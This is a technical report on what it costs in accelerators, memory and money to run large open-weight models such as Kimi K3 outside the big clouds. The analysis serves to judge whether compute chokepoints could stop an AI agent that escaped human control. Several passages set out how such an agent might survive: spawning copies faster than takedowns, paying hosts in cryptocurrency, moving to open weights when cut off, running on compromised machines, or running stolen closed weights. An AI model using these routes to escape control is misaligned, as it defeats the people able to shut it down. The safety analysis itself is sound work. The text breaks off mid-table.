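# Cost and hardware needs of running capable AI models outside the major cloud providers

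## The question and the basic concepts

An AI model is software that needs a machine to run on, and the most capable models need a large, expensive one. Most users send text to a company's servers, often in data centres belonging to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and pay for the reply. A person or firm can also run a model on its own equipment or rent servers from a smaller company. Hobbyists and businesses with confidential data do both.

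The hardware and money this takes also matter for AI safety. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it browse the web, run code or spend money in pursuit of a goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An agent in that position would still need computers and have bills to pay. People often give this as a reason to expect the damage to stay limited.

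### The argument and the reply to it

The argument has three steps.

1. An agent can act only while a model runs for it, and a capable model runs only on costly hardware.
2. A few large firms own most of that hardware, and governments know who they are.
3. Those firms, or a government giving them orders, could therefore cut off an agent that had escaped human control.

This idea is called a compute chokepoint, where "compute" means computing power. It is appealing because chips are physical goods that people can count and guard, while software can be copied for almost nothing.

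Figures on who owns AI chips support the argument up to a point. The research organisation Epoch AI began publishing them in April 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Ownership was becoming more concentrated, as the argument requires, but the data miss some owners, and the remaining 29% is still a great many chips. Owning chips also doesn't mean knowing what they are doing. Cloud companies rent their machines to strangers, and an agent with a working account may look like any other customer. For hardware outside those companies, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities must first know where it is before they can inspect it or shut it down.

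The counter-argument starts from the fact that anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of many capable models. They can then compress the weights and run them on hardware that no large firm oversees, at a price that keeps falling. Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting site can remove a model but can't recall copies already downloaded. They also judge that many AI projects now depend less on large, centralised computing infrastructure than they used to. Downloadable models lag behind closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

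*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that could pay for their own operation, responds to the objection that central control would prevent such agents. It argues that control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across providers and countries and hold its own money in cryptocurrency. That is probably right, but it concedes that control could reduce the number of such agents, and the number matters. One agent on a desktop computer may be outside all control and still do little harm, while thousands of copies running day and night could do much more.

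The claim that no capable agent can run at all without a large firm's consent is different from the claim that none can run at scale without it. A single counterexample would disprove the first, but the second is harder to settle, and more depends on it.

Both sides can cite Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Anyone may download the model, and it undercut its closed American competitors on price. Martindale (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that it also needs serious hardware to deploy at scale.

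### Weights, tokens and chips

K3 is at the large end, but it makes a convenient example for the vocabulary.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model writes in response to a given input. "Parameters" means much the same thing and is the usual word for counting them. K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Kimi's announcement. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) that the weights are a download of about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files. Most laptops can't store that much. The columnist 快刀青衣 explains in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026) that the files contain only layers of huge number tables, whereas ordinary open-source software provides code that a programmer can follow line by line. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can still run the model without understanding those numbers.

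Models read and write text in tokens. A short common word is usually one token and a long word several, so a million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words. Sellers charge by the token. According to 快刀青衣, Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens that K3 writes, about a third of the price of closed models of similar ability.

Running a finished model, called inference, can take far less hardware than training one. Bengio and colleagues describe the first stage of training as weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In October 2026, the French developer Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, along with a compressed version that runs on four Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Bengio and colleagues single out the first stage of training as particularly sensitive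 to policies on access to computing power, which makes sense because a hundred thousand chips are hard to hide. The difference between training and inference matters a lot for the chokepoint argument, because an agent on the loose already has its weights and only has to pay for inference.

These chips are accelerators, built for the arithmetic that AI models require. Most are graphics processors, or GPUs, which engineers first designed for computer graphics. The four chips for Mistral's model are B200 or B300 GPUs. Google makes its own kind of accelerator, the TPU. Gaming computers also contain GPUs, though much smaller ones, and this is the only reason the report discusses consumer hardware.

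K3 and Large 4 are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights. 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that Moonshot's licence lets developers download K3, modify it and run it on their own machines. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Customers send and receive text, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the standard definition of open source also requires information about the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met this requirement. The missing information matters to someone studying how a model was made, but not to someone who only wants to run it.

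### Four ways to run a model outside the major clouds

An agent, or a person acting for it, has four ways to run a model without an account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They differ in what the user pays for and who can stop the model from running.

| Way of running the model | What one pays for | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware one owns | Machines at the start, then electricity | The owner, and anyone able to seize the machine or cut its power or connection |
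| Servers from a smaller firm or a marketplace | Time, usually by the hour | The firm; on a marketplace, the operator and the person whose machine it is |
| An open-weight model from a host | Tokens | Each host, for its own service only |
| A closed model | Tokens | The developer, or the partner that sells access |

Few outsiders can shut off a model that runs on owned hardware. Moonshot, for example, can't disable a copy of K3 on somebody else's machine. An agent can't own hardware in the legal sense, because the law doesn't treat software as a legal actor, as Qu and colleagues point out. In practice the machine would belong to a person who helps the agent willingly, or to a victim whose computer it has broken into. The victim could turn the machine off at any moment but may not know that there is a reason to.

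A company that rents a server to an agent can close the account, which Qu and colleagues call a choke point. An agent with plenty of money may still depend on one particular host, or on an account that somebody had to open with proof of identity, and its money doesn't help when the host shuts the server down. If the agent can start new copies faster than hosts take the old ones down, the group survives even though each copy is easy to shut down. Qu and colleagues write this as an inequality between the spawning rate and the takedown rate. This is a useful way to think about the problem, but they have no measurements of either rate, and the takedown rate would surely rise once hosts began to look for the copies.

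An agent that buys access to an open-weight model by the token needs no hardware of its own. The host owns or rents the accelerators, loads the weights and answers requests from many customers. Any host can ban a customer, but the customer can then use the same model through another host. 张 (2026) reported in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean were all ready to run K3 on the day Moonshot released its weights. To cut an agent off from K3, all of them would have to act, and they would need some way to recognise the same customer under a new name. Requiring payment may not stop the agent either, since Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter, a service for buying access to language models, among those that accept cryptocurrency. Moonshot's licence sets extra terms for services above a certain revenue or number of users, which may give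 it some leverage over large hosts but gives it very little over a private person with a rented server.

Control is tightest over closed models, because every request passes through servers that the developer or a partner runs, and either can suspend an account or refuse a whole category of requests. For example, in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the experimenters asked a range of models to write a program that copies itself, and one provider's content filter blocked the request before its model could answer.

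Every option except owned hardware may still depend on a major cloud provider, because a small host may itself rent its accelerators from one. The cloud provider could then also shut the model down, but it sees only a business customer with heavy traffic, and cutting off that customer would also cut off the customer's other clients.

### Agents with and without their own weights

Many agents call a model that runs elsewhere, so a runaway agent need not be a model that has copied itself onto new machines. OpenClaw, an agent program that became very popular in early 2026, works this way. Its software is public, anyone can install it, and it calls the model over the internet. Each OpenClaw agent differs from the others in a handful of text files that hold its instructions and notes, tens of kilobytes in all.

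Copying such an agent is trivial. Somebody, or the agent itself, rents the cheapest server available, installs the public software, copies the text files and enters the access key for a model provider. The server does not need an accelerator. But the agent depends on the provider for every step, and if the provider blocks the key, the agent stops until it finds another.

No model provider can refuse service to an agent that carries its own weights, but the agent has to get a huge file onto a machine that can run it. Transferring a model of K3's size would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second, and the agent would also need accelerators. If the model is closed, the agent or an accomplice must first steal the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

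Open-weight models blur this line. An agent built on one doesn't need to smuggle anything out because it can download a fresh copy from a public site. An agent could also start as a few text files that call a commercial model, then switch to an open model if the provider closed its account. It would need to pay for the hardware, and the open model would have to be good enough for the work. In the experiment on self-copying programs, flagship models and a couple of mid-sized open-weight ones managed the task, but the smaller models that the experimenters ran on their own machines did not. Writing one program is too narrow a test to set a precise threshold, but the results suggest that the models that are easiest to run are also the least able to keep an agent running.

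Hardware hardly matters for an agent made only of text files, so any limit on it has to come from the companies that sell model access. The chokepoint argument applies directly to an agent that has its own weights.

### What to measure

How far the argument holds depends on three quantities. One is the hardware a model needs, in accelerators and memory, which varies widely. The compressed Mistral model can run on four GPUs, whereas Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, according to 爱范儿.

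Another is the running cost. A rented server costs the same each hour whether it is busy or idle, while a model bought by the token costs money only when it is used, so estimating its hourly cost requires an assumption about speed. An agent writing 50 tokens per second without a break would produce 180,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $2.70 at K3's price. The bill would be higher because providers also charge for the text a model reads, and agents reread a lot of text.

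The last quantity is revenue, the amount an agent can earn in the same hour by any means, legal or not. An agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers all its running costs, including tools, storage, payment fees and failed attempts as well as the model.

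## How much memory and how many chips a large model needs

An accelerator works at full speed only on data in its own memory, which is made of fast, expensive chips mounted beside the processor. AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B300, two of the accelerators that can run K3, each have 288 GB of this memory. The largest models need several times that much, so running one requires connecting multiple accelerators. The number depends mostly on the size of the model's weights, but the text the model is processing also takes up memory.

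### Memory for the weights

The sum for the weights is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory to store them at 16 bits each, a common precision for training, and 35 GB at four bits. Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantization, and it can reduce the model's quality.

In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, a guide for customers of the cloud host DigitalOcean, Dugan (2026) applies the formula to K3. Moonshot trained the model to work with four-bit weights, so the formula gives 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.4 TB. But the files on Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, total 1.56 TB. Explaining the other 160 GB requires knowing how the model is built.

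K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small blocks of weights called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the model card, K3 has 93 layers, 92 of which have 896 experts each. The router picks 16 per layer, and two more experts process every token. Each token therefore uses 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total.

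AMD (2026) added up the sizes of all 497,220 tables of numbers in K3's files. The experts that the router chooses from take 1,446 GB, at slightly more than four bits per parameter because the format adds a scaling factor for every 32 numbers. Everything else has about 2% of the parameters but takes 114 GB, or 7% of the space, because it is mostly stored at 16 bits per parameter. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists the attention layers and the shared experts among the parts that Moonshot didn't quantize.

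This affects how many chips a buyer needs. Eleven H200s, older Nvidia accelerators with 141 GB of memory each, have 1,551 GB in total. That is slightly less than K3's weights alone take up, although Dugan calculates that eleven would be enough to run the model.

A mixture of experts reduces the calculation and memory reading needed for each token, but not the storage. Each token uses 104 billion parameters, but all 2.8 trillion are kept in fast memory because nobody knows in advance which experts will be idle. The router chooses again for every token and in every layer. If it chose evenly and at random, 300 tokens would use more than 99% of the experts in a layer. Software can leave some experts in slower memory and fetch them when needed, but the model then writes much more slowly.

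### Memory for the text

Each token that a model writes depends on all the text before it. To avoid processing that text again at every step, the software saves two sets of numbers per token in each layer, the keys and the values. This store is the KV cache, and in a standard model its size is:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. A head is one of several units in a layer that process earlier text in parallel, and the head size is how many numbers it stores for each key or value. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, has 80 layers, 8 heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs 0.33 MB, and a text of 131,072 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, needs about 43 GB. All users of a machine can share one copy of the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so four conversations of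 that length take more memory than the weights.

Agents need a lot of this memory because they keep adding to the text they have to remember, which includes their instructions, the files they have opened and the results of earlier steps. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud firm Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at once on eight B300 GPUs. When the cache was held only in the GPUs' own memory, the system spent 60% of its text-reading work on text it had already read earlier in the session. Adding a shared store on solid-state drives raised output per GPU-hour by a factor of 3.7. WEKA sells such storage, so it had reason to pick a demanding case, but running many agents in long sessions is demanding in the same way.

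Moonshot designed K3 to need far less cache. 69 of its 93 layers keep a state of fixed size instead of a record that grows with the text. The other 24 layers store a compressed record of 576 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that makes about 28 KB per token, a twelfth of what the Llama model needs. AMD puts the cache for a text of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, at 14.5 GB. That figure is correct for one byte per number, but AMD's table lists two, which would double it. Either way, K3's weights take up far more memory than its cache, at least with few users.

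### The speed limit for one user

To write a token, the accelerators must read every active weight from memory. With a single user the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, so it sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read per second, and AMD rates the MI355X at 8 TB per second. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, the chip has to read 140 GB for each token, so it can generate at most 57 tokens per second. If it also has to read a 43 GB key-value cache for each token, the maximum falls to about 44.

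According to AMD's table, K3 reads about 137 GB per token, made up of about 26 GB of chosen experts and 111 GB of everything else. Its 104 billion active parameters would come to only 52 GB if they were all stored at four bits, but Moonshot left the parts that every token uses at 16 bits. K3 therefore reads about as much per token as the 70-billion-parameter model, although its files are eleven times as large.

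Eight MI355Xs can together read 64 TB per second, which would allow K3 to run at up to 467 tokens per second. In AMD's set-up, each chip keeps its own copy of some of the weights, and reading these duplicates lowers the limit to about 290. If K3 had to read all its weights for every token, the limit would be 41 tokens per second.

Measured speeds are lower. On Moonshot AI's discussion page for K3, a commenter summarised tests of the model with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. On Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, one user got 118 tokens per second, or 370 with a draft model. A draft model is a small model that guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in one pass. One reading of the weights can then produce several tokens, so speeds can exceed the ceiling.

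### Why one server can run many agents

Most of an accelerator's arithmetic units are idle while it waits for data from memory. By AMD's specifications, an MI355X can perform about 1,260 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. One byte holds two four-bit weights, and processing a single token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the chip performs only four operations per byte and leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused.

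Batching uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused. The software collects requests from many users, reads each weight once and applies it to all their tokens before reading the next. Each extra user uses some of that spare capacity and needs memory for another cache.

Serving many requests at once greatly increases a rack's total output but slows the response to each user. In results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026, Nexithon Technologies reported that a Vera Rubin NVL72, one of Nvidia's newest racks, generated 804 tokens per second when handling five simultaneous requests. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 61 times as many. But each user received only 32 tokens per second instead of 161, and one request in ten took more than nine seconds to return its first token.

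Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to get the full benefit of batching, because different tokens use different experts. Suppose 54 users of K3 each want their next token. If the router chose evenly, the batch would use about 62% of the experts in each layer, so the accelerators would read roughly 1,000 GB, compared with 137 GB for a single token. That is only 19 GB per token, a big saving, but each expert read would serve only one or two tokens. Because a K3 expert processes only one token in 56 on average, keeping the arithmetic units busy would take thousands of simultaneous requests. Few customers other than commercial hosts have that many.

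A group of agents can share a server in the same way. Dugan estimates that for one heavy user, buying K3 by the token is about 40 times cheaper than renting a server to run it, and notes that 40 users could also be 40 agents working for one person. The first copy needs the whole server but leaves most of it idle, so dozens more can run on it at almost no extra cost. This weakens the idea that hardware costs would limit a runaway agent to a handful of copies. However, switching off a server stops all the copies running on it.

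### Links between chips

A model that doesn't fit on one accelerator has to be split across several. One method is to cut every layer into slices, so that all the chips work on each token together. The chips have to combine their partial results, usually twice per layer, which means about 186 exchanges per token for K3. At 100 tokens per second, each exchange and the calculation before it must finish within 54 millionths of a second.

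Special links inside a server are fast enough for that, but the internet isn't. If an exchange took 20 milliseconds, a plausible delay between two cities, K3 would need almost four seconds per token.

Another method gives each machine a run of consecutive layers, and each machine sends its result to the next in the chain. The machines exchange data far less often, so scattered computers can take part. Still, K3 would fill the memory of at least 65 gaming computers with 24 GB cards, and 65 delays of 20 milliseconds add up to 1.3 seconds per token. An agent that generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts would take more than three and a half hours. The chain could work on several requests at once, so its total output could still be reasonable, but it would suit only tasks that can wait. It would also break whenever somebody turned off one of the computers, unless others held copies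 of its layers.

Large hosts use a third arrangement, in which each chip holds different experts. In nearly every layer, each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts and back. Spreading the experts across more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to store and read, and more memory for caches. This arrangement is worthwhile only if the links between chips are fast. Fast links connect eight accelerators in most AI servers and 72 in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack.

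Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published on 9 November 2026, quantifies these effects. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and links, which the usual comparison by arithmetic operations per second ignores. The index models a fixed workload of AI agents, estimates how much of it each chip could handle and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve by much more than raw speed suggests.

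A GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2023, but only 2.5 times its arithmetic speed. Linking more accelerators together also increases the capacity of each one. With the same generation of chip, each accelerator has about 1.9 times as much capacity in a rack of 72 linked accelerators as in a group of eight. Nexithon Technologies reports some of these figures.

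These figures are modelled for hosts with many customers, and they are a poor guide to the speed a single agent would get. But they do affect the chokepoint argument. Li (2026) estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its arithmetic capacity, which grew 2.6 times. Much of the gain depends on equipment that only a data centre can house. If the five largest owners of AI chips also own most of the linked racks, which seems likely, their share of inference capacity is even higher than the 71% they have by the usual measure.

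Nvidia's own comparisons also show older hardware falling further behind as models grow. The company reports that, per megawatt of power, the GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output as an H200 server with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times as much with the larger K3. Nvidia sells the racks, and these figures are for the most favourable case. The links between chips don't account for all of the difference, because the H200 also lacks circuits for four-bit arithmetic. On a separate benchmark of coding agents, Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200. A server with eight H200s would thus support about eleven agents at the speed required by the benchmark.

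### What it takes to load K3 and to serve it well

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, but the model can run on eight if each has 288 GB of memory. Dugan and the user's summary of the vLLM guide both give this as the minimum, and AMD has tested it.

Eight such accelerators have about 2.3 TB of memory. In AMD's set-up, the weights take 205 GB on each chip, slightly more than an eighth of the total because some are duplicated. A text of a million tokens adds about 15 GB per chip, bringing the total to 71% of the memory. Six accelerators would barely hold the files, but Dugan says that software divides layers most easily over two, four or eight chips, and that hosts generally rent these accelerators one or eight at a time.

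AMD's engineers showed that the model starts and gives correct answers by running it on 1,319 school mathematics problems, with text length capped at about 16,000 tokens. They expressly made no claim about speed.

Dugan estimates that such a server could run 40 full-length requests at once, based on about 600 GB of free memory and 15 GB per request. That assumes the eight chips can pool their free memory. In AMD's set-up, every chip keeps its own copy of the cache, which leaves room for only about six requests of a million tokens, or about fifty of 128,000. The estimate of 40 is therefore too high for the simplest way of running the model, though a host could fit more requests by assigning different users to each chip.

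The difference between loading a model and serving it is clearer on older chips. Another user of Moonshot AI's discussion page got K3 working on sixteen H200s in two servers. The hardware had enough memory, and by the formula it should have produced a few hundred tokens per second, but a single request got 16.8. The user blamed the chips' lack of four-bit circuits, which forces them to convert the weights before using them. Traffic between the two servers probably also slowed the model. Total output rose to 147 tokens per second with 54 requests, but the median reply then took 60 seconds instead of 28.

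Memory was also tight in that test. The cache had room for about 309,000 tokens across all users, less than a third of the longest text that K3 accepts. With 54 agents, each would have had fewer than 6,000 tokens, too few for most long tasks. The test used the standard settings, which reserve some memory, so reserving less could have made room for more tokens.

Running the model took some skill as well as a download and a rented machine. A fault in vLLM loaded 130 GB of weights onto each chip instead of 98 GB, which left no useful room for the cache. The user switched to another program, SGLang, and fixed two further problems before the model ran. An agent that can do serious programming could probably do the same.

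Moonshot recommends 64 chips for efficiency, explaining in Kimi's announcement that inference benefits from larger groups of accelerators with fast links between them. Split evenly over 64 chips, K3's weights take up about 24 GB on each, and nearly all the remaining memory can hold caches for the thousands of requests that keep the experts busy. A company selling K3 by the token needs this efficiency to compete on price, but for an agent whose only goal is to keep running, the relevant number is eight chips.

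### How the largest open models have grown

Open models have grown quickly. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. K3 followed a year later with 2.8 times as many parameters and more than three times as many active ones. Moonshot says its models were the largest open models in nine of the twelve months before K3's release.

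| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at four bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.5 TB |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB (actual files 1.56 TB) |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion | 52 billion | 0.5 TB |
| MiniMax-M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 1.37 TB |

The active parameter count for Large 4 comes from Stanciuc, and the count for M4 comes from Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro is between the extremes, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Hardware companies still use it for benchmarks, although DeepSeek has also released V4.1 Flash.

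As of 4 December, the Chinese developer MiniMax had announced M4 but not released its weights. The model is almost as large as K3 but uses a third fewer parameters per token, so it should be cheaper to run. It can also move its KV cache to solid-state drives. According to Local Model Watch, M4's technical report describes higher throughput on Huawei's Ascend 950DT than many smaller open models reach on a GB300. The Ascend chip has half the GB300's memory and 13% of its computing power. If others confirm this result, control over Nvidia's chips will matter less for models of this size.

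Accelerators have grown along with the models. Moonshot AI's guide for Kimi K2.6, a later version of K2, shows how to run it on one server with eight H200s. K3 needs one server with eight B300s. In both cases the largest open model of its time fitted into a single recent server, but that server has become more expensive and harder to find.

An agent doesn't need the largest model either, and one with dangerous abilities can run on far less hardware than K3 requires. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, has 744 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3. A chart from Mistral shows that GLM 5.3 scored 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while K3 scored 21%. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 also built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in Epoch's offline tests, without human help. At four bits,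 its weights would take about 372 GB, which fits on two 288 GB accelerators, though the tests don't show how well it would do at that precision.

### The size of closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose the size of their leading models, but outsiders can estimate it from the amount of computation used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text. For Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3 × 10^24 operations.

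The reverse calculation is much less certain because it requires guesses about both the computing power and the amount of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If one of them used that full amount on 50 trillion tokens, it would have about 330 billion active parameters and, with the same active share as K3, about 9 trillion in total. This estimate is more likely too high than too low, since 10^26 is an upper limit and some of the computing goes into later stages of training. The true total could well be one or two trillion.

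Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high, which would make size estimates based on them too high as well. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Under the same assumptions, Grok 4 would have about 1.7 trillion active parameters and 45 trillion in total, which is hard to believe. Kaplan's remark concerns only Claude, so Epoch's figure for Grok may be right and the assumptions about its training wrong.

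At four bits per parameter, a model with 9 trillion parameters would take 4.5 TB of memory. Three servers with eight 288 GB accelerators each would hold it, with room for a cache. A model with 1 trillion parameters would fit on four of these accelerators. Someone who stole the weights of a leading closed model would therefore probably need between four and 24 accelerators to run it.

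## Shrinking a model with quantization and smaller specialised models

K3 needs eight large accelerators even though Moonshot stores most of its weights at about four bits each. Anyone who wants to run a capable model on less hardware can store the weights in even fewer bits, or switch to a smaller model that handles only some of the tasks. Both approaches work up to a point, but they reduce ability more than simple tests suggest.

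### Rounding a row of weights

Quantizing to four bits replaces each 16-bit weight with the nearest of 16 values, the most that four bits can distinguish. The top line of this table shows eight made-up weights.

| Original weight | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.31 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.24 | −0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit code | 4 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | −6 |
| Restored weight | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
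| Error | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The largest weight is 0.70 and the largest signed four-bit integer is 7, so a simple method uses a scale (the distance between grid values) of 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest integer, which becomes the weight's code. The file holds only the codes and the scale, and the software multiplies each code by the scale to recover the approximate weight.

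The average error is 0.0225, about 7% of the average weight. A model multiplies weights by its inputs and adds up the products, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If every input were 1, the original row would add up to 0.38 and the restored row to 0.40.

At two bits, the same method can use only the codes −1, 0 and 1. Five of the eight weights become zero, and the average error rises to 0.145, or 47% of the average weight. Real weights behave similarly. Measurements released with QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed version of K3, show errors of about 4% at four bits, 18% at three and 45% at two.

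Many methods also shift the grid, because a group of weights may not be centred on zero. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, write the operation for N bits as:

code = round(weight ÷ scale) + zero point, cut off at 0 and 2^N − 1

restored weight = scale × (code − zero point)

With a zero point of 8, the codes in the table would run from 2 to 15 instead of −6 to 7.

### Blocks, scales and outliers

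If the fifth weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would rise to 1.0 and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. Large models do contain a few numbers far bigger than the rest, called outliers, and each one reduces the precision of every weight that shares its scale.

The usual way to confine the error from an outlier is to divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. Smaller blocks need more scales, which take up space. In MXFP4, the format Moonshot chose for K3's experts, 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for 4.25 bits in all. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and takes 4.5 bits per weight, as *QATFactory* (2026) explains. In both formats, the four-bit codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. These values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

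The formats also differ in how finely they can set the scale. *Four Over Six* (2025) points out that each MXFP4 scale is twice the one below it. A block whose largest weight is 0.70 would ideally have a scale of 0.70 ÷ 6, or 0.1167. The nearest MXFP4 scale is 0.125, which restores the weight as 0.75. NVFP4 can use 0.1172, which restores it as 0.703. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), this keeps at least one value in every block of 16 at close to 8-bit precision.

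Another remedy is rotation, a reversible calculation that mixes many weights so that none stands out. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that rotation makes MXFP4 more accurate but NVFP4 less accurate when combined with simple rounding. With more careful rounding, MXFP4 came within 1–2% of NVFP4's accuracy.

The choice of format hardly matters for K3. Nvidia (2026) converted the experts to NVFP4 and many of the attention weights from 16 bits to 8, then ran six tests. The largest drop was from 80.6% to 79.8%, on a test of customer-service agents. The download is still about 1.6 TB, because the extra scales take up more space than the 8-bit attention weights save.

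### Quantizing after training or during it

Most people who compress a model use post-training quantization, which starts from the finished weights. They run a small sample of text through the model, record each layer's outputs, and choose scales and rounding that keep those outputs close to the original. The best-known methods are GPTQ (2022), which adjusts later weights to make up for the rounding of earlier ones, and AWQ (2023), which protects the weights that affect the output most. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues found that post-training quantization does more damage the more text a model has trained on.

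A model compressed to low precision can score poorly because the sample text was poorly chosen. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to compress a 4-billion-parameter model to three bits. The model came from Qwen3, an open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests was 28% when the sample was Wikipedia text and 65% when it was worked mathematics problems, compared with 73% for the original model.

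The alternative is quantization-aware training, in which the model calculates with rounded weights while it learns. Each correction goes to a full-precision copy of the weights, which the software then rounds again for the next step. Over thousands of steps, the weights settle at values where rounding does less harm. Moonshot trained K3 this way starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. When a Hugging Face user asked for a 16-bit version in *BF16 when?*, others replied that there isn't one.

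Zheng and colleagues developed a version of this training for two and three bits. The compressed model writes an answer, the original model gives its probabilities for each next token in that answer, and training moves the compressed model's probabilities towards them. Earlier methods trained on fixed texts, so the model got no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which build up. Before this training, repetitions made up about 7% of a 2-bit model's first 4,000 tokens and 21% of those after the 8,000th. After 100 training steps, the figure was about 1% throughout.

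### Measured losses at eight, four, three and two bits

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to eight causes almost no loss in performance. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested ten combinations of model and customer-service task and found none that did significantly worse at eight bits than at 16. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes a similar result for a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters.

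Quantizing a model to four bits reduces its accuracy little if the method is good. On six reasoning tests, Lian and colleagues measured an average of 74.8% for Qwen3-30B at full precision and between 74.1% and 77.3% at four bits, depending on the method. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% at full precision and 61.2% at four bits with plain rounding, but between 70.7% and 73.2% with the other four-bit methods. Each test had 100 questions or fewer, so differences of a point or two mean little.

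At three bits, the scores varied more. The 30-billion-parameter model scored between 64.4% and 74.7%, and the 4-billion-parameter model between 45.7% and 67.1%. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, the smaller model lost at most 3.3 points on average, so anyone who checked only those tests would have missed most of the decline.

Zheng and colleagues went down to two bits. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming, science and following instructions.

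| Model | 16 bits | 3 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, new training | 2 bits, GPTQ | 2 bits, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
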